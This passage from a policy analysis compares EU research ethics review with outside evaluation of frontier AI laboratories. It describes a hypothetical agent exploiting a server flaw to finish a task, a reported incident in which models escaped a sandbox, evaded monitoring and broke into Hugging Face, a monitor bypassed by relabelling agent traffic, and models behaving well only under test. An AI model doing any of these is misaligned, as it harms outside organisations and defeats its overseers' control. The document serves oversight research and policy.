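In the researchers' favor, spammers and governments will not ask an ethics committee before they try the same thing, and a study with volunteers who know they are talking to software may reveal little about how well it works. A committee with binding authority would therefore have had to weigh a real benefit against the deception. It might have approved a version without the invented rape victim, or one the moderators had agreed to.

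### The four compared

| Review | Timing | Leverage | Scope | Best evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | After the proposal, before the money | The institute withholds the grant | Effects on society, including misuse | Four of 16 interviewees named a concrete change |
| NeurIPS and similar conferences | After most of the research | The conference can refuse the paper, but authors can take it elsewhere | Participants, data, misuse and social effects | At ICLR, 17% of 446 resubmitted papers changed methods or procedures |
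| US research ethics committees | Before researchers involve participants | The study cannot start without approval | Participants only | No agreed measure |
| Zurich faculty committee | Before the experiment | Advice only | Participants and the platform's rules | The researchers disregarded key parts of the advice |

The US committee has the firmest legal power of these reviews but no agreed measure of success. Some of the best data come from conferences, whose reviewers have hardly any power over authors. The difference is mostly due to openness. Nishi and colleagues could count changed papers because ICLR publishes the ones it rejects. For an EU project, the equivalent documents would be the original proposal, the experts' requirements and the project's later reports. The Commission already has all of these, so it could make the same comparison without running a new experiment.

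A similar study of EU projects would probably find more change than the 17% at ICLR, because authors can submit a rejected paper to another conference a few months later, but a consortium can't take a rejected plan elsewhere and keep its grant. EU requirements also stay in force for the whole grant, whereas a conference has no control over authors after rejecting them. That advantage depends on reviewers setting a requirement, which they now do for few projects.

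The EU's procedure is closer in scope to Stanford's than to a traditional ethics committee's, since the EU and Stanford both ask about people outside the study. Stanford's experience suggests that asking every AI applicant about misuse, with examples, brings up risks that a general question would miss. However, Stanford's panel was reviewing work by colleagues at the same university and could telephone many of them, which two experts reading a 20-partner consortium's proposal for the EU cannot do with the applicants.

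## Which frontier AI risks the EU review would notice

Debate about the strongest AI models centres on a few dangers. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It might deceive people, for instance by following its developers' rules only when it appears to be under test. Developers might lose the ability to correct or stop it. Or it might do so much AI research that new models arrive faster than anyone can test them.

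The EU forms include a question that applies to weapons and cyberattacks, and questions that partly apply to deception and loss of control, but none about AI that speeds up AI research. Applicants also have to answer the questions before the model exists.

### Who looks for crime, terrorism and weapons

Under the European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021), the separate security appraisal, not the ethics experts, handles help with a biological attack. It also handles help with most cyberattacks, since they are crimes.

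The security appraisal starts with its own form. *Security Appraisal Procedure* (Chondrogianni, 2021) lists three main questions: whether the project involves classified information, whether its results could be misused, and whether any national restrictions or other security issues apply. If the Commission has flagged the topic as security-sensitive, every proposal in line for funding then goes to national security experts. Most topics in Horizon Europe's civil security section are flagged this way, according to *Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026).

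A funding call for language models might not have it. In that case, the funder's staff examine the proposal if the applicant answers "yes" on the form. They can also step in after a "no" if they spot a problem. Officials in the Commission's home affairs department then decide whether to involve the national experts.

According to Martínez-Garcia's *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*, there are 58 of these experts, and they usually work for a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs or justice. They can restrict who sees a report, classify it, require a security officer or advisory board, or recommend changes to the work. They can also refuse funding outright, which a first ethics assessment can't do. The grounds for refusal are that the information is too sensitive or that the team isn't fit to handle classified material.

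Martínez-Garcia's list of potentially sensitive subjects includes explosives and weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure, intelligent surveillance, organised crime and digital security. A general-purpose model belongs to none of these subjects but could be useful in several. A security reviewer would probably notice a project to design new proteins more easily than a chatbot that can also answer detailed questions about virology.

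The Commission's descriptions of the security experts' job also differ. Misiak says the purpose is to deal with results that someone could use for crime or terrorism. The slides *Security Appraisal Procedure* (November 2025) give the scope as "protection of EU Classified Information (no ethics assessment, no dual-use, no restrictions)". On the narrower reading, experts would look for classified information. A model trained on public web pages contains no EU classified information, but it might still guide a novice through a dangerous experiment.

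Most of the security measures suit the narrower reading, because they limit who may read a document. Such limits work well for a study of weak points in airport security, one of the examples in the Commission's misuse note, and could also work for a report on how a model helped with a mock cyberattack. The experts could in principle recommend restricting the model itself, but they advise before the grant is signed, when there is no model to examine. Chondrogianni also notes that their scrutiny "is not a technical re-evaluation of the proposal".

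### An invented project

Suppose that six universities and two companies propose to train a general-purpose language model on web text in 24 languages. They plan to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. They also plan to test the model as an autonomous agent by giving it a computer with internet access and assigning it jobs such as repairing software and running small machine learning experiments. Training ends in month 20, the agent tests run until month 30, and then the consortium releases the weights. Each part of this hypothetical project is ordinary AI research.

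In the ethics self-assessment, the team answers "yes" on AI and on personal data, since web pages contain many names. According to the University of Ljubljana, each of the two explanatory sections is limited to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, though the team can add an annex. For the question on discrimination, the team plans to compare the model's errors across languages. For the question on human decision-making, it writes a paragraph about the researcher who will supervise the agent. Under "plausible alternative uses", it discusses disinformation.

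These could all be good answers, but the team could give them without asking whether the agent might work around the supervisor. The European Commission guide says that systems should enable human oversight, but the team can satisfy that by promising a stop button.

The team answers "no" to the misuse question on the security form because its model will be weaker than those companies already sell, so criminals will gain little from it. That argument is reasonable, but a weaker model with open weights can still be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that its owner monitors. Security reviewers will read the proposal only if the funder's staff doubt the answer.

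Two ethics experts then screen the proposal. Suppose they refer it to a full assessment because of the web crawling. The assessment panel could require the team to test whether the model can help with pathogens or cyberattacks, keep the agent off the open internet, and show the test results to an independent advisor before release. But a panel assembled because of a data protection problem may not include anyone who has run such tests.

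In month 23, the agent can't finish a software task because it lacks access to a server. It finds a security flaw, uses it to get in and completes the task. The funder could start a check over what the European Commission calls "unexpected new activities", but the plan already included agent tests, and only the result is unexpected. A careful team would report the break-in, but a team in a hurry might fix the server and count the task as a success.

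The procedure has no fixed stage at month 30. Unless a reviewer tied a condition to the release, the consortium can publish the weights. It can't recall them, because other people will have copies.

| Risk | Question most likely to raise it | Why the invented project could slip through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with biological weapons | The security form's question on misuse; the guidance names such weapons | The team has to suspect the ability before training |
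| Help with cyberattacks | The same question | The team plans to repair software, not to attack it |
| Deceptive behaviour | The AI question on covert or deceptive systems | The examples suggest systems that people design to deceive, while this behaviour would be unintended |
| Loss of human control | The AI question on human decision-making | It asks how humans keep control over decisions, which the team can answer without testing whether the agent evades control |
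| AI that speeds up AI research | None; only the open-ended questions on social effects and other issues | The team regards machine learning experiments as a harmless test task |

### Abilities nobody can describe yet

The hypothetical team could easily wait eight months between the call deadline and the signed grant, then train its model for another 20. Its answers about misuse would be more than two years old by the time the model was ready. Developers can predict fairly well how average error will fall as a model gets larger, but they are much worse at predicting when it will gain a particular ability, such as exploiting a software flaw.

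Applicants can still get some idea of their model's capabilities in advance by testing an existing open model of similar size and assuming that theirs will be at least as capable. They can also make conditional promises, for example to withhold the weights if the model passes a certain test. A reviewer could check such a promise much more easily than a general commitment to responsible AI. Applicants aren't asked for one on the EU form, though a panel could turn one into an ethics requirement.

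In its misuse note, the Commission usefully tells applicants to consider risks that will outlast the project and harm that could arise if others modify or enhance the results. Modification is a serious problem for open-weight models, because a small amount of further training can remove their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The team should therefore test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

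But the note's two worked examples are the airport study and a reconstructed virus. Its paragraph on AI says only that projects "must" adopt ethics by design, an approach Dainow and Brey describe as voluntary. Neither the note nor the AI questions mention testing a model for dangerous abilities.

### Language models the EU has paid for

The EU already funds projects much like the invented one, but without the agent tests. The best known is OpenEuroLLM, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. It aims to build a family of open models that cover all official EU languages and comply with the AI Act, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. Hajic says the calls that funded OpenEuroLLM and another project, LLMs4EU, totaled about €80 million plus supercomputer time.

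That money comes from Digital Europe, a programme for putting digital technology into use, not from Horizon Europe. The same European Commission ethics guide covers both programmes, so OpenEuroLLM's applicants would have had the same AI questions to work from.

*OELLM's Deliverables* lists 11 items for the OpenEuroLLM project, and none has ethics or safety in its title. The closest is an evaluation report covering "multilingual and regulatory aspects", due on 31 January 2028, the same day as the final models. The first models were due 18 months earlier, in July 2026, along with the evaluation software, so the team may well have tested them before release. But on this schedule, the public would not get the main report on those tests until the final models were due.

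OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* promises more evaluation results, "including AI safety", but it is less clear which dangers that covers.

TrustLLM, a Horizon Europe project, is building an open model, initially for the Germanic languages. CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* lists 17 public deliverables, none of them an ethics document. One is a dataset for measuring bias against minority groups, a risk that the ethics form covers directly. Another, titled "Alignment data", consists of examples for teaching a model to follow instructions, and its description mentions no tests for deception or loss of control.

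The projects may have done ethics work that doesn't appear in these lists, since Horizon Europe projects normally keep ethics documents on file and some may be confidential. The projects also aren't necessarily dangerous. EuroLLM-22B, another European open model, has 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* presents that as small enough for academic institutions to run. Requiring the same tests of every small translation model as of the strongest systems in the world would be wasteful.

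The next model may be harder to dismiss as small. In June 2026 the Commission selected a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open "frontier" model in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model* reports that entrants in the competition had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters. This project would be a natural place for ethics reviewers to start asking about frontier risks before training.

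### Computing time

These projects need computing power as well as money. AI Sweden announced in December 2025 that OpenEuroLLM had received 10 million GPU hours on European supercomputers. A GPU hour is an hour's use of one of the processors that train AI models. In March, OpenEuroLLM (2026) still described securing more computing power for the final models as a significant challenge.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, allocates time on them through its own calls. It is unclear whether these calls involve anything as thorough as the ethics appraisal. There seems to be no public case of EuroHPC refusing computing time, or attaching conditions to it, because of what a model might be able to do.

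An allocation of computing time would be a good moment to ask about risks, because it comes closer to training than the original grant does, and the amount of computing power is one of the best early clues to how capable a model will be. The AI Act also uses this clue. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. If OpenEuroLLM used all its 10 million processor-hours on one model, and each processor managed 100 to 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total would be between about a third of that threshold and one and a half times it. The project will probably stay below the threshold, because it will divide its hours between many models and experiments.

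EUROPA could well exceed the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters would then reach the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model of that size, Llama 3.1, on about 15 trillion. EUROPA would need fewer operations if only some of its parameters were active for each token.

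### What the AI Act exempts

Much of the research stage falls outside the AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. So the invented consortium would have few duties under the Act for most of its 30 months, though data protection and other EU laws would still apply.

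The exemption for scientific research probably wouldn't cover a model that anyone can download and use for any purpose. The exemption for development ends when the model reaches the market, which includes free distribution as part of a commercial activity. The release could easily meet that condition because the consortium includes two companies. It is less clear whether a purely academic release would.

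The Article 2(8) exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent in a sealed test environment is clearly still in development. If it emails strangers or logs in to live websites, a regulator could argue that this is real-world testing. But the Act defines real-world testing in terms of a system's "intended purpose", and a general-purpose agent may not have a specific one.

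Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties that apply once a model is on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Provider | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
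| Open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary of the training data |
| Model with systemic risk, open or not | All of the duties in the first row, plus evaluation and adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the notice could be due before training ends. If the hypothetical model will cross that threshold, the AI Act therefore adds a checkpoint that the ethics procedure lacks. If it stays below the threshold, the consortium can publish the weights without testing for dangerous abilities, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

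The Act's introductory text already names most of the risks missing from the ethics form, including biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, "unintended issues of control", and models that copy themselves or train other models. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further and calls on providers of the largest models to assess the risks of losing control of a model and of a model helping with cyberattacks. The ethics reviewers could therefore borrow a list of risks from another part of the Commission.

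Under the Act, exempt research should also follow recognised ethical standards. For an EU-funded model, the ethics appraisal is one of the main ways to enforce those standards before release. The two sets of rules therefore rely on each other, but neither provides for close scrutiny during the period when the hypothetical agent breaks in, at month 23.

### Whether broad wording is enough

Defenders of the procedure can reply that ethics experts may already raise every one of these risks. The criteria for referral include "significant negative social impacts" and widely disputed fields of research, and frontier AI is plainly one of those fields. An expert could justify referring the invented project to a panel with one sentence saying that the agent might act outside its operators' control and harm outsiders.

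Broad wording also stays useful as AI changes. A detailed list of AI dangers from 2021 would probably have left out autonomous agents, and reviewers might have treated anything unlisted as safe. A good expert who follows the field could use the current criteria to require almost any sensible test.

That argument is stronger on what experts are allowed to do than on what they are likely to do. The examples given for "negative social impacts" point a reader towards disinformation and lost jobs rather than an agent that resists correction. Specific examples of misuse helped Stanford's toxicity researchers recognise the problem in their own work, whereas EU experts seldom flagged misuse even when it had its own heading.

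The Commission could easily test how its experts read the criteria. At their training in July 2022, it divided them into six groups and gave each group one of three practice cases, with up to 30 minutes to read it and prepare their reports. At the next training, it could include a proposal for an open-weight agent as a practice case and count how many groups mention cyberattacks, deception or loss of control without being prompted.

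## What the evidence implies for oversight of frontier AI laboratories

In July 2026, a break-in much like the invented one occurred during an internal test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also lists three cases in which models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, got into other organisations' systems during security tests, and one such case at Meta.

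Most frontier AI research is privately funded, so no ethics panel could have held up OpenAI's test by withholding a grant. The lead scientist of the coeliac study redesigned it to get the funding, but a panel that objected to OpenAI's sandbox could only have sent the company its objections.

Much of the rest of funder review could apply to frontier AI companies. Outside experts could read a plan before the work starts, set conditions and check later that the company has met them. Someone other than the company could choose the experts, as the Commission does for its reviewers. Natural points for a review include the start of a large training run and the first use of a new model inside the company. However, the company would still need a reason to wait for the experts' answer.

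### What could replace the grant

Law is the most direct substitute for a funder's ethics review, because a company can't opt out of it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its safety rules. California's SB 53 requires them to send a state office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The AI Act's duties mostly begin when a model reaches the market. But none of these laws makes a company wait for approval before it trains a model, as a funder can.

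EuroHPC could attach conditions to the processor hours it gives a university or a consortium like EUROPA, much as a funder does with a grant. It could not impose such conditions on OpenAI or Anthropic, which get their computing power commercially.

As customers, governments could also buy AI only from developers that accept outside assessment. This would put the most pressure on companies that depend on public contracts. But a government may want a model badly enough to waive the condition, just as an ethics panel is unlikely to refuse a project for doing what the Commission's call for proposals asked for.

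In the nineteenth century, insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered, and they could price the risk because boilers exploded fairly often. Nobody has a comparable claims record for losing control of an AI system, and the worst losses could exceed anything an insurer could pay. A break-in at another company's servers is closer to an ordinary cyber claim, so an insurer could reasonably ask for proof that a developer's test environments are sealed. A rich company could still go without cover unless the law required insurance.

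Voluntary agreements bind companies the least, but outside evaluators have so far gained access to the leading laboratories through them. Companies have some self-interest in these agreements. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Such losses give the company a reason to prevent accidents that are expensive for itself, but less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

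### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

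OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them.

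In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory and one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, and that this is not comparable to an employee's access.

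These evaluators resemble the EU's ethics advisors more than its reviewers, since the organisation under review invites them in:

| | EU ethics advisor | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints them? | The project | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff that Transluce sends |
| Who pays? | The project | METR takes no fee, but uses Anthropic's models free of charge | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
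| What do they see? | Meetings, technical reports, draft papers | Internal tools, staff and non-public data | Selected models, training records and test results; Transluce can ask for more |
| When do they enter? | Usually near the start of the grant, then often once a year | While models are in development, with no planned end | During training and internal use, for six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo) |
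| Can they publish? | Only with written approval from the project or funder | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions and possible delays |
| Can they stop work? | No, but they can ask the funder for a check | No announced power to do so | No announced power to do so |
| Does anyone record what changed? | Sometimes, in reports to the funder that usually stay confidential | METR publishes its findings, but there is no regular public list of fixes | Apollo and Transluce plan public reports, but there is no regular public list of fixes |

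The right to publish is the biggest improvement on the EU model, because METR can release its conclusions about Claude even if Anthropic dislikes them.

The right to publish has large gaps. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. This excludes some of the systems the public has most reason to ask about, since the Hugging Face break-in involved internal models. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

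### What the first assessments found

METR tried the method at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An EU reviewer, working from a description of the monitoring system, would almost certainly have missed it.

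In a similar test since then, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's agent monitoring and found several vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. If OpenAI is right, the review led to changes in a safety system, and the EU's public records show no comparable result for any AI project.

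Reviews have also affected companies' documents. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and wrote that both the report and the review went through several revisions as the two organizations exchanged evidence. The next spring, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not support its own conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. A better argument is useful if a company relies on it to decide what to train, but like most of the changes that ethics reviewers requested at NeurIPS, it can leave the model unchanged.

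The most ambitious assessment so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research, the risk the EU's forms have no question about. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

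According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check that evidence. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

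None of these assessments is known to have stopped a training run or prevented a harm. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident only after it happened. They had six days on site and could not query the model involved. The new assessments at OpenAI have barely begun and provide no evidence yet. Even so, outsiders know more about what METR found in a few months than about what the EU's ethics advisors have found in more than a decade.

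### Review before a large training run

Suppose a developer had to submit a plan before each large training run, and outside experts could clear it, attach conditions or refuse it.

There is good evidence for evaluating models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but other findings also support early evaluation. Charnock and colleagues report that while OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises tests may behave well only while it is being tested.

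All of that supports review during training, not necessarily before it. Reviewers can't learn from a plan what a model will be able to do, but they can learn about its training environments, meaning the tasks and scoring rules from which it learns. If a coding task rewards a model for passing tests that it can edit, reviewers could spot that before training starts. Anthropic already reviews its environments for incentives to seek power, but by its own account it has not measured how well this works, and some bad environments got through. Outside reviewers could read a random sample and count the problems the company missed.

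Developers will object to the delay. The EU normally allows eight months from the call deadline to a signed grant, though ethics review takes up only part of that. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in eight months as it used to make in fifteen. A review that took eight months would let any competitor that did not have to wait, possibly a less careful one, take the lead.

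A better design would cut most of the delay. Reviewers could examine a company's methods a few times a year instead of starting over with every model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent, since it assessed companies rather than individual models and METR intended to repeat the exercise regularly. Reviewers could also agree in advance on test results that would pause a run. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can stop and resume, although idle processors are expensive. Competition is harder to address, and a rule covering every large developer would deal with it much better than a promise by one.

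A more serious worry is that the reviewers might not know what to ask for. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A panel could therefore approve a dangerous run in good faith. It could still check simpler things, such as whether the sandbox is sealed and who can halt the run.

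Evidence from the laboratories themselves therefore supports outside scrutiny during training. No frontier developer has yet needed a panel's permission for a training run, so the argument for letting a panel refuse one relies on an analogy with grants.

### Binding conditions with follow-up checks

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on its decisions. Under the second proposal, a serious finding would become a condition with a deadline, and an evaluator would return to test the fix.

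The best support comes from the conferences, where authors usually met NeurIPS's conditions for acceptance but seldom changed their methods once ICLR's reviewers no longer had power over them. This evidence applies to AI companies only by analogy. The need for follow-up checks has direct support, since OpenAI says it patched its monitoring but no outsider has confirmed this.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a milder version. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. The company could reject recommendations, but it would have to publish which ones it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, eventually, to government.

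The strongest objection is that the evaluators may be too close to the company to enforce anything. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no payment for assessments but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Most importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't end its regulator's oversight.

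METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

But METR has not behaved like a captured reviewer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The objection about team size is also weaker than it looks, because one person found the monitoring flaw in three weeks. A small team can show that a safeguard fails, though not that a company of thousands has no other failures.

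Evaluators can also be made more independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several evaluators at each company, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unfavorable report. It would also rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could solve the staffing problem, but it could also make the evaluator less independent if it comes to depend on the partnership. A public body could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators, much as the Commission chooses its own ethics reviewers. This argument also rests on analogy,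 but the EU's experience with advisors whom projects choose and pay gives little reason to prefer letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

### Published reasons for each decision

A developer could also be required to publish why it went ahead with a training run or release, what its evaluators recommended, and what it did about each recommendation.

ICLR's open reviews let outsiders measure what ethics flags changed, but nobody can do this for iBorderCtrl. Cotra gives another reason for openness that applies specifically to frontier AI. Where no accepted standard exists, an auditor's verdict is one more opinion, and other researchers need the evidence behind it to develop a standard.

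Secrecy is a more serious obstacle here than it was for the lie detector. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that training details are commercially sensitive. The material redacted from the acceleration study included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. Good evidence of how fast a company is progressing may also help its competitors keep up.

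A developer could still publish a lot without revealing that. For the flaw in Anthropic's monitor, an entry might read, "Monitor agent traffic whatever its label; fixed in April; retested by an outside evaluator in May" (the dates are invented). The evaluator could see the full evidence and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions, as METR already does. In 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions to its sabotage report justified on balance. Redactions could also expire, as confidentiality did under the iBorderCtrl grant, but probably much sooner, because frontier AI methods go out of date quickly.

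Secrecy limits outside checks on frontier laboratories, as is now well documented. It is uncertain whether publication would make the laboratories safer, and the NeurIPS analogy is only mildly encouraging, since many authors there discussed harms but few took steps to reduce them. A published reason is therefore most useful when it names a specific change that someone else can test.
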